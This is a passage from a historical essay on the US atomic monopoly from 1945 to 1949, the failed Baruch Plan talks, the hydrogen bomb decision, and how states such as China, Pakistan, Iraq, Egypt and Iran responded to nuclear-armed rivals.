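In June 1947 the Soviet Union finally described the inspection it would accept. Countries would keep their own mines and plants. Inspectors would visit them at intervals and could make special investigations if they suspected a violation, but could not live on site. Most of the commission thought this was much too weak, and the Americans said it amounted mainly to checking books and reports. Inspectors who saw only declared plants from time to time would have had trouble finding grounds to suspect a hidden one. The majority's second report gave the Authority very wide powers of search,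 though inspectors would need a warrant or special consent in some cases. It passed in September, with the Soviet Union voting against it and Poland abstaining.

The commission declared an impasse in its third report, in May 1948. The Security Council took up the matter on 16 June (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the commission's three reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the Assembly had no power to enforce the plan.

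The Soviet Union then changed its position and proposed that the ban and the control agreement take effect at the same time. This answered the earlier American objection to disarming first, but most members still refused because Moscow had not offered stronger inspection. The two sides also could not agree on quotas for each country's production of atomic energy. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarizes a Soviet directive of November 1948 that called quotas useless without a ban on the weapons. The General Assembly suspended the talks a year later, after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

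### Why the talks failed

Many critics at the time blamed the failure of the talks on the American wish to stay ahead. Wallace lost his cabinet post in September 1946 after publicly criticizing American policy towards Russia. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, he said the next month that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the impasse. Baruch accused him of "misinformation or complete distortion".

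The record largely supports Wallace's criticism that the American position was inflexible. American officials disagreed about the veto, but the Department of Energy found that they never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages. They also thought they had time. Byrnes had told Baruch that the Russians knew little about atomic energy. The American offer may still have been sincere. The United States proposed to hand the most powerful weapon in the world to an international agency, though only at the end of a process whose pace it would largely control.

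Soviet secrecy was just as large an obstacle. According to the historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, the Soviet government closed the country to foreigners more tightly after the war than it had during the purges of the 1930s. Gromyko objected to foreign managers and resident inspectors on grounds of sovereignty, and a gentler American timetable would not have removed that objection. The clearest evidence is that the two sides remained deadlocked over inspection in 1948, even after Moscow stopped insisting that the ban come first.

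Zaidi and Dafoe go further and say that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet evidence for this is good. Holloway reads the cables as an attempt to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly by offering a reasonable-sounding alternative, and Skobeltsyn's complaint fits this reading because he worried about how the Soviet position appeared. The American evidence is more mixed. By autumn the Americans mainly wanted a vote that would isolate Moscow, but Acheson, Lilienthal and the scientists had spent months on a plan they believed in, and Baruch seems to have believed in his penalties.

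Relations were also worsening for other reasons. Early in 1946 the Canadian government exposed a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic information, and the Soviet Union missed its deadline for withdrawing troops from Iran. These events made Congress less willing to share anything. Later crises cannot have caused the talks to fail, because both sides had set out their main positions by the end of June 1946, nine months before Truman announced his policy of aid to countries resisting communism and two years before the Berlin blockade. But the wider quarrel did make it harder for either side to back down.

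### Whether any plan could have passed

The best direct evidence of how the Soviets would have received a more generous American offer is a private conversation in October 1946 between Lindsay and Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat. Sobolev said that his country was not interested in Baruch's proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. This was only one diplomat's remark, and Lindsay never formally offered Stalin a halt in production. But the remark is consistent with Stalin's actions at home, where Kurchatov was about to start the first Soviet reactor.

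Stalin's approval of inspection a few weeks later is the strongest evidence on the other side, because it shows that he would change his public position when it was harming him. His 1947 offer was still far less than any American administration could have taken to the Senate. The historian Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have admitted more inspectors if Washington had recognized Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu rightly says that nobody can prove or disprove this. Such a bargain would at least have offered Stalin something he wanted, but he already controlled most of Eastern Europe and had little reason to give up his bomb programme in return for recognition.

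Both governments also had reasons to let the talks drag on. The Americans thought their monopoly would last for years, while Stalin knew his scientists were working to end it. A treaty requiring matching steps from each side would have tested both governments more fairly. It might also have slowed the Soviet programme if Stalin had accepted it, but he seems unlikely to have done so at any point.

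Truman might also have had trouble if the Soviets had accepted the American plan. Bechhoefer wrote that by January 1947 the United States had demobilized so far that Soviet acceptance would have left it "naked". He thought this might explain why the American delegation never said when the United States would give up its bombs.

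## What the monopoly could and could not achieve, 1946–1949

When the UNAEC approved Baruch's report in December 1946, the United States had nine atomic bombs. Few people in the American government or armed forces knew the number, and Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime. The Department of Energy (1993) eventually published the figures for each year of the monopoly:

| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in the stockpile | Combined yield in kilotons |
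|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 4,190 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, reaching 235 bombs in 1949, but the official figures come from the successor to the agency that made the weapons. By either count, the arsenal was tiny by later standards. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet from NNSA, the agency that now maintains the weapons, puts the peak at 31,255 warheads in 1967.

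The air force could not have delivered even these few bombs quickly. From 1946 until mid-1948, only thirty to thirty-five American bombers could carry one, as Avey notes. These B-29s were based in New Mexico and needed foreign airfields to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took almost two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 practice runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

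American planners expected the Red Army to overrun continental Europe in about six months, or as few as two by some estimates. Western troops would retreat to Britain and the Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet cities, and the United States would then raise an army to fight its way back. Late in 1948 the secretary of defense asked what the bombing would accomplish. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a study by Harmon, Rice and four other officers, answered him in May 1949. At the time, the air force planned to attack seventy urban areas in about thirty days. The study estimated that this would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not make the Soviet government surrender. Most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, although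 fuel shortages would slow them later.

Even this estimate was optimistic. Harmon and his colleagues had to assume that every bomb reached its target area and that half of them fell within 3,000 feet of the aiming point, an error less than a third as large as in LeMay's exercise. The Soviet Union had also just survived a war that killed ten times as many people as Harmon and his colleagues expected the bombing to kill. They still wanted the air force to use the bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

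### Buying up the uranium

Groves tried to prolong the monopoly by gaining control of the world's uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust, which bought rights to uranium and thorium ore. Belgium granted it the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. The Belgian foreign minister's letter on the deal, published by the State Department, mentions ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (roughly 1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide.

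Groves (1945) reported on 3 December that the Trust's members controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. The figure did not include uranium still in the ground, and he noted in the same letter that South Africa and Sweden had large deposits of poorer ore. American geologists thought usable deposits were rare enough to justify trying to control them all, as Physics Today's *The secret search for uranium in cold war Morocco* explains.

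The scheme hampered the Soviet programme, but it rested on a mistaken belief that ore was scarce, which also misled American intelligence. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a factory there was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. The shipments were enough for the Soviet Union to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The CIA's analysts thought the Soviet Union could not possibly have that much ore, so they relied on prewar geological surveys and largely disregarded the calcium.

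### Guessing the date

Gordin collected most of the forecasts below in *How Long Until Armageddon?* Irving Langmuir, a General Electric chemist who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, gave his forecast to *Time*'s Science column.

| Who | When | Forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 6 years | 1951 |
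| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in secret | 1960–1965 |
| Irving Langmuir | 1946 | 3 years | 1949 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably 5 years | Mid-1953 |
| Actual test | | | August 1949 |

Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that they would not have one "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this was a bad guess. That July, the CIA's director told Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The agency's first estimate, in 1946, was that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, so its estimates became less accurate over time.

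People with more access to secrets tended to guess later dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew how short of ore the Soviet Union was and how hard it had been to build the American plants. Industrialists encouraged his confidence, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. In May 1945 a DuPont official told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things", even with the American blueprints. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but did not consider how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice to overcome them. Many forecasters also failed to say whether they meant a reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal, and some kept saying "five years" year after year.

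An official who expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s had little reason to hurry into a war.

### The case for an ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought there was reason to hurry, because he expected that once two hostile powers had atomic bombs, they would sooner or later fight a war that might destroy civilization. He argued that only an international government with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent this, and that only the United States was strong enough to set one up. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join, the West should put pressure on it "even to the extent of risking war". He was fairly sure it would then agree. He also thought the Baruch Plan was generous and wanted Moscow made to accept it.

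By 1948 Russell was less confident that a threat would be enough. In a private letter that May, he predicted that in a war the Red Army would overrun Western Europe, which might be lost to civilization for centuries. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. That November he said in a talk at Westminster School in London that if Soviet policy did not change, the West would have to choose between war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, and submission. He told the BBC in 1959 that he did not repent of these views. He had expected the Russians to give way, but thought nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

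Others reasoned similarly. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country it was not firmly allied with make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's plants before they became dangerous. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told a party conference in October 1948 that the West should press its demands "before the Russian Communists have got it too". He hoped this would bring a settlement without bloodshed.

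Russell's argument depends on two predictions: that an arms race would end in atomic war, and that Stalin would yield to an ultimatum. The first has not come true so far, but several later crises came close, and Russell could not have known the outcome. The second was doubtful even then, since the ultimatum would have used a threat to force Stalin to accept international control, an approach Stimson had given up on in 1945. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have had to defeat and occupy a huge country, and then be ready to do the same to the next country that started a bomb programme.

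### Why no attack came

The United States lacked the means to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme with an air strike. It had no agents inside the Soviet Union and knew little about where the plants were or how far the work had progressed. An attack to stop the bomb would therefore have meant bombing Soviet cities and industry in general, with no assurance of hitting the key laboratories and reactors. The American stock of atomic bombs was also very small until 1948, the year before the monopoly ended.

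Soviet armies were close enough to Western Europe to hold it, in effect, hostage. According to Avey, the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions in 1948 and could raise 320 within a month of mobilizing. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions and a few brigades to meet an attack. Churchill's staff had studied a surprise attack on Soviet forces in the summer of 1945 and advised against it.

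The American public was also tired of war. The political scientist William Spaniel argues that this weariness helped lead the Soviet Union to build the bomb. In his model, a state will hold off building if its opponent keeps making concessions worth more to it than a bomb. The opponent has a reason to continue the concessions as long as the state could start building at any time. The arrangement fails if the opponent cannot fight a preventive war now but will be able to later, because it can end the concessions at that point and threaten to attack if the state tries to build. A state that foresees this will build while it is safe. In Spaniel's account, Stalin faced this choice because Americans would not fight another war in the late 1940s but might be willing to once they had recovered.

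This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, and it explains how a holder's restraint can make a rival hurry. A remark by Stalin, quoted by Avey, gives it some support. After the 1949 test, Stalin said that if the Soviet Union had been a year or eighteen months later, it might have had the bomb "tested" on itself. But he said this after the danger had passed, and he could have been thinking of the growing American arsenal rather than a change in public mood. Both made an American attack more likely over time, so we cannot tell from the Soviet case alone which of them mattered.

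Truman clearly had moral objections to using the bomb, but their influence is also difficult to weigh, since nobody offered him a preventive strike that was likely to work. He objected more strongly to starting an atomic war than to fighting one. In July 1948 he told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. That September he nonetheless approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and said that he would give the order if he had to. The plan that Harmon and colleagues examined was for a war forced on the United States by Soviet aggression.

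### The Berlin blockade

The American nuclear monopoly did not deter Stalin from challenging the United States directly over something he cared about. On 24 June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet atomic test, the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, cutting the roads, railways and waterways that linked them to the western zones of Germany. The United States, Britain and France were preparing to create a West German state and had just introduced a new currency. Stalin wanted them to abandon the plan or, failing that, to leave Berlin.

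But Stalin kept the challenge limited. Avey lists steps that Soviet forces could have taken but did not. They never jammed the radar that guided the airlift supplying the city, and Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed the air routes. They also allowed a good deal of trade between West Berlin and the surrounding Soviet zone. The Soviet army in Germany was not preparing to attack. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

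Avey thinks fear of an atomic war helps explain this caution. The Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow, six days after the blockade began. Gromyko recalled that the General Staff had worried about what ten or fifteen American bombs could do to Soviet cities. But Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an atomic response when they made decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other good reasons to avoid war with the United States, including its industrial strength and the damage his country had suffered in the Second World War.

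The one American attempt to signal a nuclear threat seems to have made no difference. In July 1948 the United States announced that it was sending sixty B-29s to Britain. The aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it. Soviet behaviour was much the same before and after they arrived.

The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, but it probably helped keep it from turning into a war. There is no good evidence that it forced Stalin to end the blockade, which the airlift had made useless. Holloway concludes, and Avey agrees, that the monopoly made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise. The monopoly thus gave the United States some deterrence but made an agreement on atomic control harder to reach.

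### How states confront a nuclear power

Avey built his wider theory on this kind of behaviour. Besides limiting its aims, a state without the bomb may seek a powerful ally or appeal to world opinion so that its opponent has more to lose from a nuclear strike. A state with a weak army can take more risks than one with a strong army, because it poses little danger to the nuclear power. The Soviet Union could have overrun much of Europe, so it had to make clear that it was not about to do so.

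Avey counts sixteen wars under a nuclear monopoly and nineteen between states without nuclear weapons. The sixteen mostly fit this pattern. He found no evidence that the non-nuclear side threatened the nuclear power's survival or arsenal in any of them, and ten took place entirely outside the nuclear power's territory. The gap in income per person between the two sides was typically three to five times as large as in wars between non-nuclear states. Nuclear powers tend to be rich, which would produce part of this gap anyway, so Avey also checked which disputes turned into wars. A larger share did when the nuclear power was at least three times as rich per person as its opponent, but the result was much weaker when he applied the same threshold to military spending per soldier. Israel is an awkward case because it fought larger coalitions. The number of wars is also small, and Avey did not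 control for other causes.

Several studies that Avey discusses find that nuclear superiority helps in a crisis. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states facing non-nuclear opponents tend to prevail, and quickly. Matthew Kroenig found that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win, though he studied crises between two nuclear states, which are less relevant to a monopoly. Marc Trachtenberg, and separately Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, concluded that the American advantage brought real benefits in early Cold War crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann disagree in part, because they think nuclear weapons help states defend what they have but are poor tools for making others give way.

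Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Avey asks why non-nuclear states enter such confrontations, while Beardsley and Asal measure who prevails, counting a nuclear state as prevailing if its opponent makes concessions or backs down. Berlin would be a success by that definition, even though the airlift was mainly responsible for the outcome. A high success rate therefore does not show that the bomb caused the successes. It does suggest that a rival facing a monopoly has grounds to expect to do badly in a crisis, and so has a reason to want a bomb even if it doubts that the holder would ever use one.

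### The test in August 1949

The Soviet Union kept its test of 29 August 1949 secret, but Stalin did not know that the United States had begun regular flights to look for radioactive debris. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes. On 9 September the CIA's director reported to Truman an "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific.

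Burr (2009) describes how scientists confirmed the finding. More aircraft collected samples, British crews found further traces north of Scotland, and the US Navy analysed rainwater. The private company Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory examined the debris separately and established that it came from a recent fission explosion. The air force concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb exploded between 27 and 30 August. On 20 September, with this work nearly finished, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

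Burr explains that Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy so that the Americans would not speed up their weapons work. They had good reason to worry, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs even at the end of 1951. The monopoly was over, but the United States still had an enormous lead, and its officials now had to decide whether to extend that lead.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

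A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted a crash programme to build one, as did Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work. At the end of October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against a crash programme. Most of them thought the United States should never build such a weapon, because its main use would be to kill vast numbers of civilians.

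Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors inside the Soviet Union, because any country developing the bomb would have to test it, and others could probably detect the explosion from a distance. They also thought the American arsenal of fission bombs would be enough for retaliation if somebody cheated. The pledge would have required much less of Moscow than the Baruch Plan, and it avoided the inspection problem that had defeated the UNAEC. It would not have stopped either side from doing the theoretical work in secret.

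The commission voted three to two against a crash programme, but Truman did not follow its advice. On 31 January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with Acheson, now secretary of state, Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon and, when they said yes, replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the decision that day. In April his officials completed NSC 68, a policy paper that called for a huge military build-up, partly in response to the Soviet bomb. Burr also thinks the Soviet test emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South that June.

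The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. It exploded with a force of about ten megatons, more than twice that of all the bombs in the 1949 stockpile combined. Nobody had proposed the pledge to Stalin. Andrei Sakharov had joined a Soviet group working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. He later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

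## States that later faced a nuclear-armed rival without a bomb of their own, 1949–2026

After August 1949, a state that feared one nuclear power could look to another for protection, an option Stalin never had. Some states that faced a nuclear-armed adversary built bombs anyway, others tried and failed, and Egypt gave up early. The important facts in each case are what the threat was, how the leaders understood it, what the nuclear power did to stop them and how the attempt ended.

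### Britain, an ally that built anyway

Britain had no reason to fear an American attack, so its decision to build the bomb makes a useful comparison with the others. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and at Hyde Park in 1944 Roosevelt had agreed to continue the collaboration after the war. Congress did not know about this agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which banned passing secret atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain.

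In October 1946 a committee of British ministers discussed building an enrichment plant. Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the ministers responsible for the economy, objected to the cost. Michael Perrin, an official at the meeting, recalled decades later that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and turned the discussion in favour of the plant. According to Perrin, Bevin said he did not want any successor to have the kind of conversation he had just had with James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, and that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, and five other ministers approved the bomb in January 1947, at a meeting that Dalton and Cripps did not attend.

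Security played some part in Britain's decision to build the bomb. Attlee wrote in August 1945 that the only answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city, and in 1947 no treaty obliged the United States to defend Britain. But the Soviet Union was more than two years from its first test, and Bevin was complaining about Washington rather than Moscow. *Past and Future Proliferators*, a chapter by the political scientist Mark Bell, describes British nuclear weapons as a way to avoid depending on the United States and to maintain Britain's position in the world. Bell sees the same motives in France, which tested a bomb in 1960.

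The Americans used their position to bargain. In January 1948 Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States have the Congo's uranium for two years. In return it received a limited exchange of information that excluded weapons. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, and the United States began to share weapon designs in 1958, after the British had shown that they could build a hydrogen bomb. The McMahon Act made the British more determined to be independent, but their chiefs of staff had asked for a British bomb before Congress passed the law.

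### China, 1955–1964

China had much better reasons to fear an American nuclear attack. Chinese troops attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, and on 30 November Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, later claimed that a nuclear warning had brought about the 1953 armistice, though historians doubt that any clear warning reached Beijing. In September 1954 Chinese guns began shelling Quemoy, an island held by the American-backed government on Taiwan. The following March, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet.

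Mao approved a bomb programme on 15 January 1955, two months before that remark. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), attribute the decision to American nuclear threats. They are probably right, but the threats that influenced him must have been earlier and vaguer. Mao also had new opportunities that winter, because prospectors had found uranium in southern China a few months before and Moscow was about to announce help with peaceful atomic research.

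Like Stalin, Mao belittled the bomb while he was trying to get one. He had called it a paper tiger in 1946, and less than two weeks after approving the programme he told the Finnish ambassador that the Americans could not wipe out China with their small stack of atomic bombs. He was more candid in 1956, when he spoke of not wanting to be bullied. Avey reads that remark as a wish to remove an advantage China's opponents had in making threats. In Holloway's account, Stalin also feared pressure more than attack.

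Unlike Stalin, Mao had a nuclear ally. By Chinese accounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev advised him in October 1954 to rely on Soviet protection and spend China's money on the economy. But Khrushchev needed Mao's political support, and in October 1957 he promised China a sample bomb and the technical data to copy it. He broke this promise in June 1959, while negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States, and recalled all Soviet specialists the next summer. Soviet protection had also looked doubtful during a second crisis over Taiwan in 1958, when Khrushchev waited until China had offered to negotiate before publicly promising to treat an attack on China as an attack on the Soviet Union.

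The Soviet specialists left behind a half-finished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which Chinese engineers completed. The Chinese named the bomb project 596 after June 1959, the date of the letter in which Moscow refused to send a sample bomb. They kept the project going through a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

The United States considered using force to stop China from building a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists tactical nuclear strikes on the plants and sabotage by agents from Taiwan among the options Kennedy's officials examined. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether Khrushchev would join in or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the military balance very little. It also warned that American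 intelligence might not know where all the plants were and that China could rebuild them. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

China tested a uranium bomb of about 22 kilotons a month later. The Americans had expected a plutonium bomb because they did not realize how far the Lanzhou enrichment plant had progressed. The bomb did not make China safe immediately. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear plants during a border conflict in 1969.

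### Pakistan and India

Pakistan decided to build a bomb before India had one. In December 1971 the Indian army defeated Pakistan and helped East Pakistan become Bangladesh, leaving Pakistan with less than half of its former population. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, gathered the country's scientists in Multan in January 1972 and asked them for a bomb. India first tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Bell links the Pakistani vow to "eat grass" if necessary with the humiliation of 1971, but Bhutto had used the phrase in 1965, when he was foreign minister and India's bomb was only a possibility.

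At first the threat to Pakistan was mostly conventional. India had defeated Pakistan repeatedly and had a far larger army and economy, and what remained of Pakistan was easy to invade. India's nuclear test added urgency. A few months later A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch company in the enrichment business, offered Bhutto his services. He brought centrifuge designs home and set up an enrichment plant at Kahuta.

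India came close to bombing that plant. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi looked into a joint raid with Israel in 1982 and 1984 and once approved an attack, but called it off at the last minute. Her son Rajiv considered another in 1986–87. Indian officials feared foreign condemnation, and Pakistan might have retaliated, since its own officials were considering raids on Indian nuclear plants in 1984. Instead of attacking, the United States persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plutonium extraction plant to Pakistan, and in 1979 it cut off aid to Pakistan. It restored the aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

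Pakistan could build nuclear weapons by the mid-to-late 1980s. India had exploded a device in 1974 but had not built an arsenal, and *Past and Future Proliferators* reports that Pakistan's success finally pushed Rajiv Gandhi to build one. This complicates Sagan's security model, in which China's bomb leads to India's and India's leads to Pakistan's. India faced a Chinese monopoly for more than twenty years before it had usable weapons. The Himalayas protected it from a Chinese invasion, and Bell cites several scholars who think India's leaders cared more about becoming a major power than about any particular threat.

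Pakistan's case also shows that a stronger state can lose some of its freedom to retaliate when its rival gets the bomb. When Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1965, India struck back deep inside Pakistan. When they did so again in 1999, after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Indian forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told that a second front might be necessary, reportedly answered in shock that the Pakistanis had a nuclear bomb.

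### Iraq and the Osirak strike

Historians know more about Saddam Hussein's reasoning than about that of most other leaders who wanted a bomb, because American forces captured recordings of his private meetings when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Hal Brands and David Palkki used these and other captured records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) and found that he wanted a bomb largely to counter Israel's. In 1978 he told an audience at a military university that if Arab armies advanced, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb, and they would have to stop unless they had one too. He thought an Arab bomb would let them fight a long conventional war to win back the land Israel had taken in 1967.

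Saddam also believed that Israel was plotting against him, and he may have been showing off to his subordinates in some of these remarks. But the plan he described was for an attack. In Jervis's terms, he was driven more by hope of gain than by fear of loss. An Israeli promise never to strike first would not have satisfied him, because his objection to the Israeli bomb was that it kept him from starting a war.

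Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France in the 1970s. The reactor was officially for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants, had it under safeguards. Israel did not trust this arrangement and approached Iran about a joint attack as early as 1977. Iran declined, but it bombed the reactor itself, with little effect, a few days after Iraq invaded in September 1980. Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused "another Holocaust".

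Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded from Iraqi sources that before the strike destroyed the reactor, Iraqi scientists had studied ways to build a bomb but Saddam had not organized a serious effort to do so. The scientists would have found it hard to make enough plutonium for a bomb at Osirak without the French engineers or the inspectors noticing. After the strike, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of Iraq's best physicists, from detention and put him to work enriching uranium in secret.

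After Israel destroyed a reactor that was open to inspectors, Saddam replaced it with plants hidden from them. He had said he wanted a bomb at least three years before the raid, but the raid seems to have turned that wish into a programme. In the raid's defence, Iraq still had no bomb in January 1991, almost ten years later, though slow work and the war with Iran explain some of that delay. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's government started a crash effort to build one bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War cut it short. Fuhrmann notes that American aircraft missed several nuclear sites because nobody in Washington knew about them. Inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after the war.

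Preventive strikes do not always have this effect. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have started again. Syria had no team of its own comparable to Jafar's, and a civil war began there in 2011.

### Egypt, which did not build

Egypt had at least as much reason as Iraq to fear the Israeli bomb. It bordered Israel, fought it in 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, and lost the Sinai peninsula in 1967. In December 1960, when the world learned of the Israeli reactor at Dimona, President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Israel probably assembled its first crude devices just before the June 1967 war.

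Nasser's nuclear programme never matched his words. Egypt's small Soviet research reactor was much too weak to make plutonium for a bomb, and its attempts to buy a larger one failed. Moscow reportedly refused to supply nuclear weapons and offered a vague promise of protection. According to Fuhrmann, Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in the 1967 crisis, but Israel attacked first and wiped out most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

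After that defeat Egypt had little money for anything but rebuilding its army. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It went to war with Israel for limited aims in 1973, as Avey's theory would predict, and made peace in 1979. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 and still has no nuclear weapons.

Israel made it easier for Egypt to abstain by keeping its bomb secret. Because Israel never announced a test, Egyptian leaders did not have to respond to one publicly. The United States sent experts to Dimona in the 1960s and told Nasser that they had seen no sign of a weapons programme. The reassurance was false, but it came when Egypt might have committed itself to building a bomb. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen puts more weight on domestic politics. She argues that leaders who want foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear programmes that would frighten away investors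 and allies. This explanation fits Anwar Sadat, who turned Egypt towards the West in the 1970s, much better than Nasser, who had already let the programme languish.

### Iran before the strikes

Iran has been close to a bomb for years but, as far as outsiders know, has not built one. Its leaders have faced several threats. Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons in the 1980s while pursuing its own bomb, American troops occupied two neighbouring countries after 2001, and Israel has nuclear weapons that it does not acknowledge.

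Iran ran an organized project to design a nuclear weapon and, according to American intelligence and the IAEA, stopped it in 2003. This was soon after opponents of the regime had exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant and the United States had overthrown Saddam Hussein. Fear may therefore have halted the project, and it may also have helped to start it. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted close inspection and strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

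President Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the agreement's limits. From 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In March 2025, American intelligence officials had said Iran was not building a bomb.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

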